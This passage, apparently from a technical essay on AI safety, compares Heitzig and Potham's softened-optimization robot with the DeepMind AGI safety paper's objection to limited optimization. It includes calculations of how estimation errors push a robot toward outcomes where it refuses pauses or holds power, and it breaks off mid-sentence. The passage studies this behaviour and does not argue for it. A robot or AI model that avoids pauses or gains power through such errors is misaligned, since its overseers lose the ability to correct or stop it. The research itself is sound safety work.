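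The theorem concerns most objectives, whereas human power is a particular one, chosen partly to discourage the robot from taking control. The theorem applies more directly to the errors in the robot's estimates. Suppose 100 outcomes are equally good for people, the robot accepts a pause in only one of them, and the errors are independent and equally large. The robot then ends up in one of the other 99 outcomes 99% of the time, at every β_r (own calculation). Softening changes how strongly the robot follows its errors, but not which outcomes the errors favour. A base distribution that favoured accepting pauses would change the odds.

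The result is weaker for a robot that makes a random choice at every step. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Many outcomes in which a robot holds power require a long series of deliberate steps. A very soft robot would rarely complete such a series, whether it led to power or to something helpful.

### Whether softness is worth its price

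Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly an AI system optimizes would probably not be worthwhile, because the limit would restrict planning and execution everywhere, including where the objective is sound. Heitzig and Potham accept some loss of measured power because they expect their measure to miss something important and want to reduce the resulting damage.

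The DeepMind paper judges safety methods partly by whether systems using them can remain competitive, so a method that makes a system much worse at its tasks fails that test even if it makes the system safer. Heitzig and Potham, by contrast, judge the robot only by human power. They accept a slow robot as long as people keep their options, but a confident mistake could permanently remove those options.

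How much softness reduces performance depends on the task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and at each step one action is 1 bit better than ten others. With β_r = 5, the robot picks the best action 76% of the time, so it gets all 100 steps right about once in 650 billion attempts (own calculation). This supports DeepMind's objection for long jobs in which every step has to be right. If the robot can correct its mistakes, as it could when looking for a key, softness mostly just slows it down.

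A robot could, however, optimize strongly where people have tested its estimates and weakly in unfamiliar situations, which would answer part of the objection. It would need a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar situations, and neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers provides one. The DeepMind paper calls for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance.

Both sides also assume, perhaps wrongly, that a system needs more optimization to discover how to exploit its objective than to find the behaviour its designers want. The DeepMind paper describes this as the intuition behind limited optimization, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* similarly concludes that limited optimization contains the risk. In the example with ten good actions and one misjudged one, the assumption holds up to a β_r of about 1.75. At the railway junction it fails from the start, because the collision has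 the highest score and the robot has only four settings to search.
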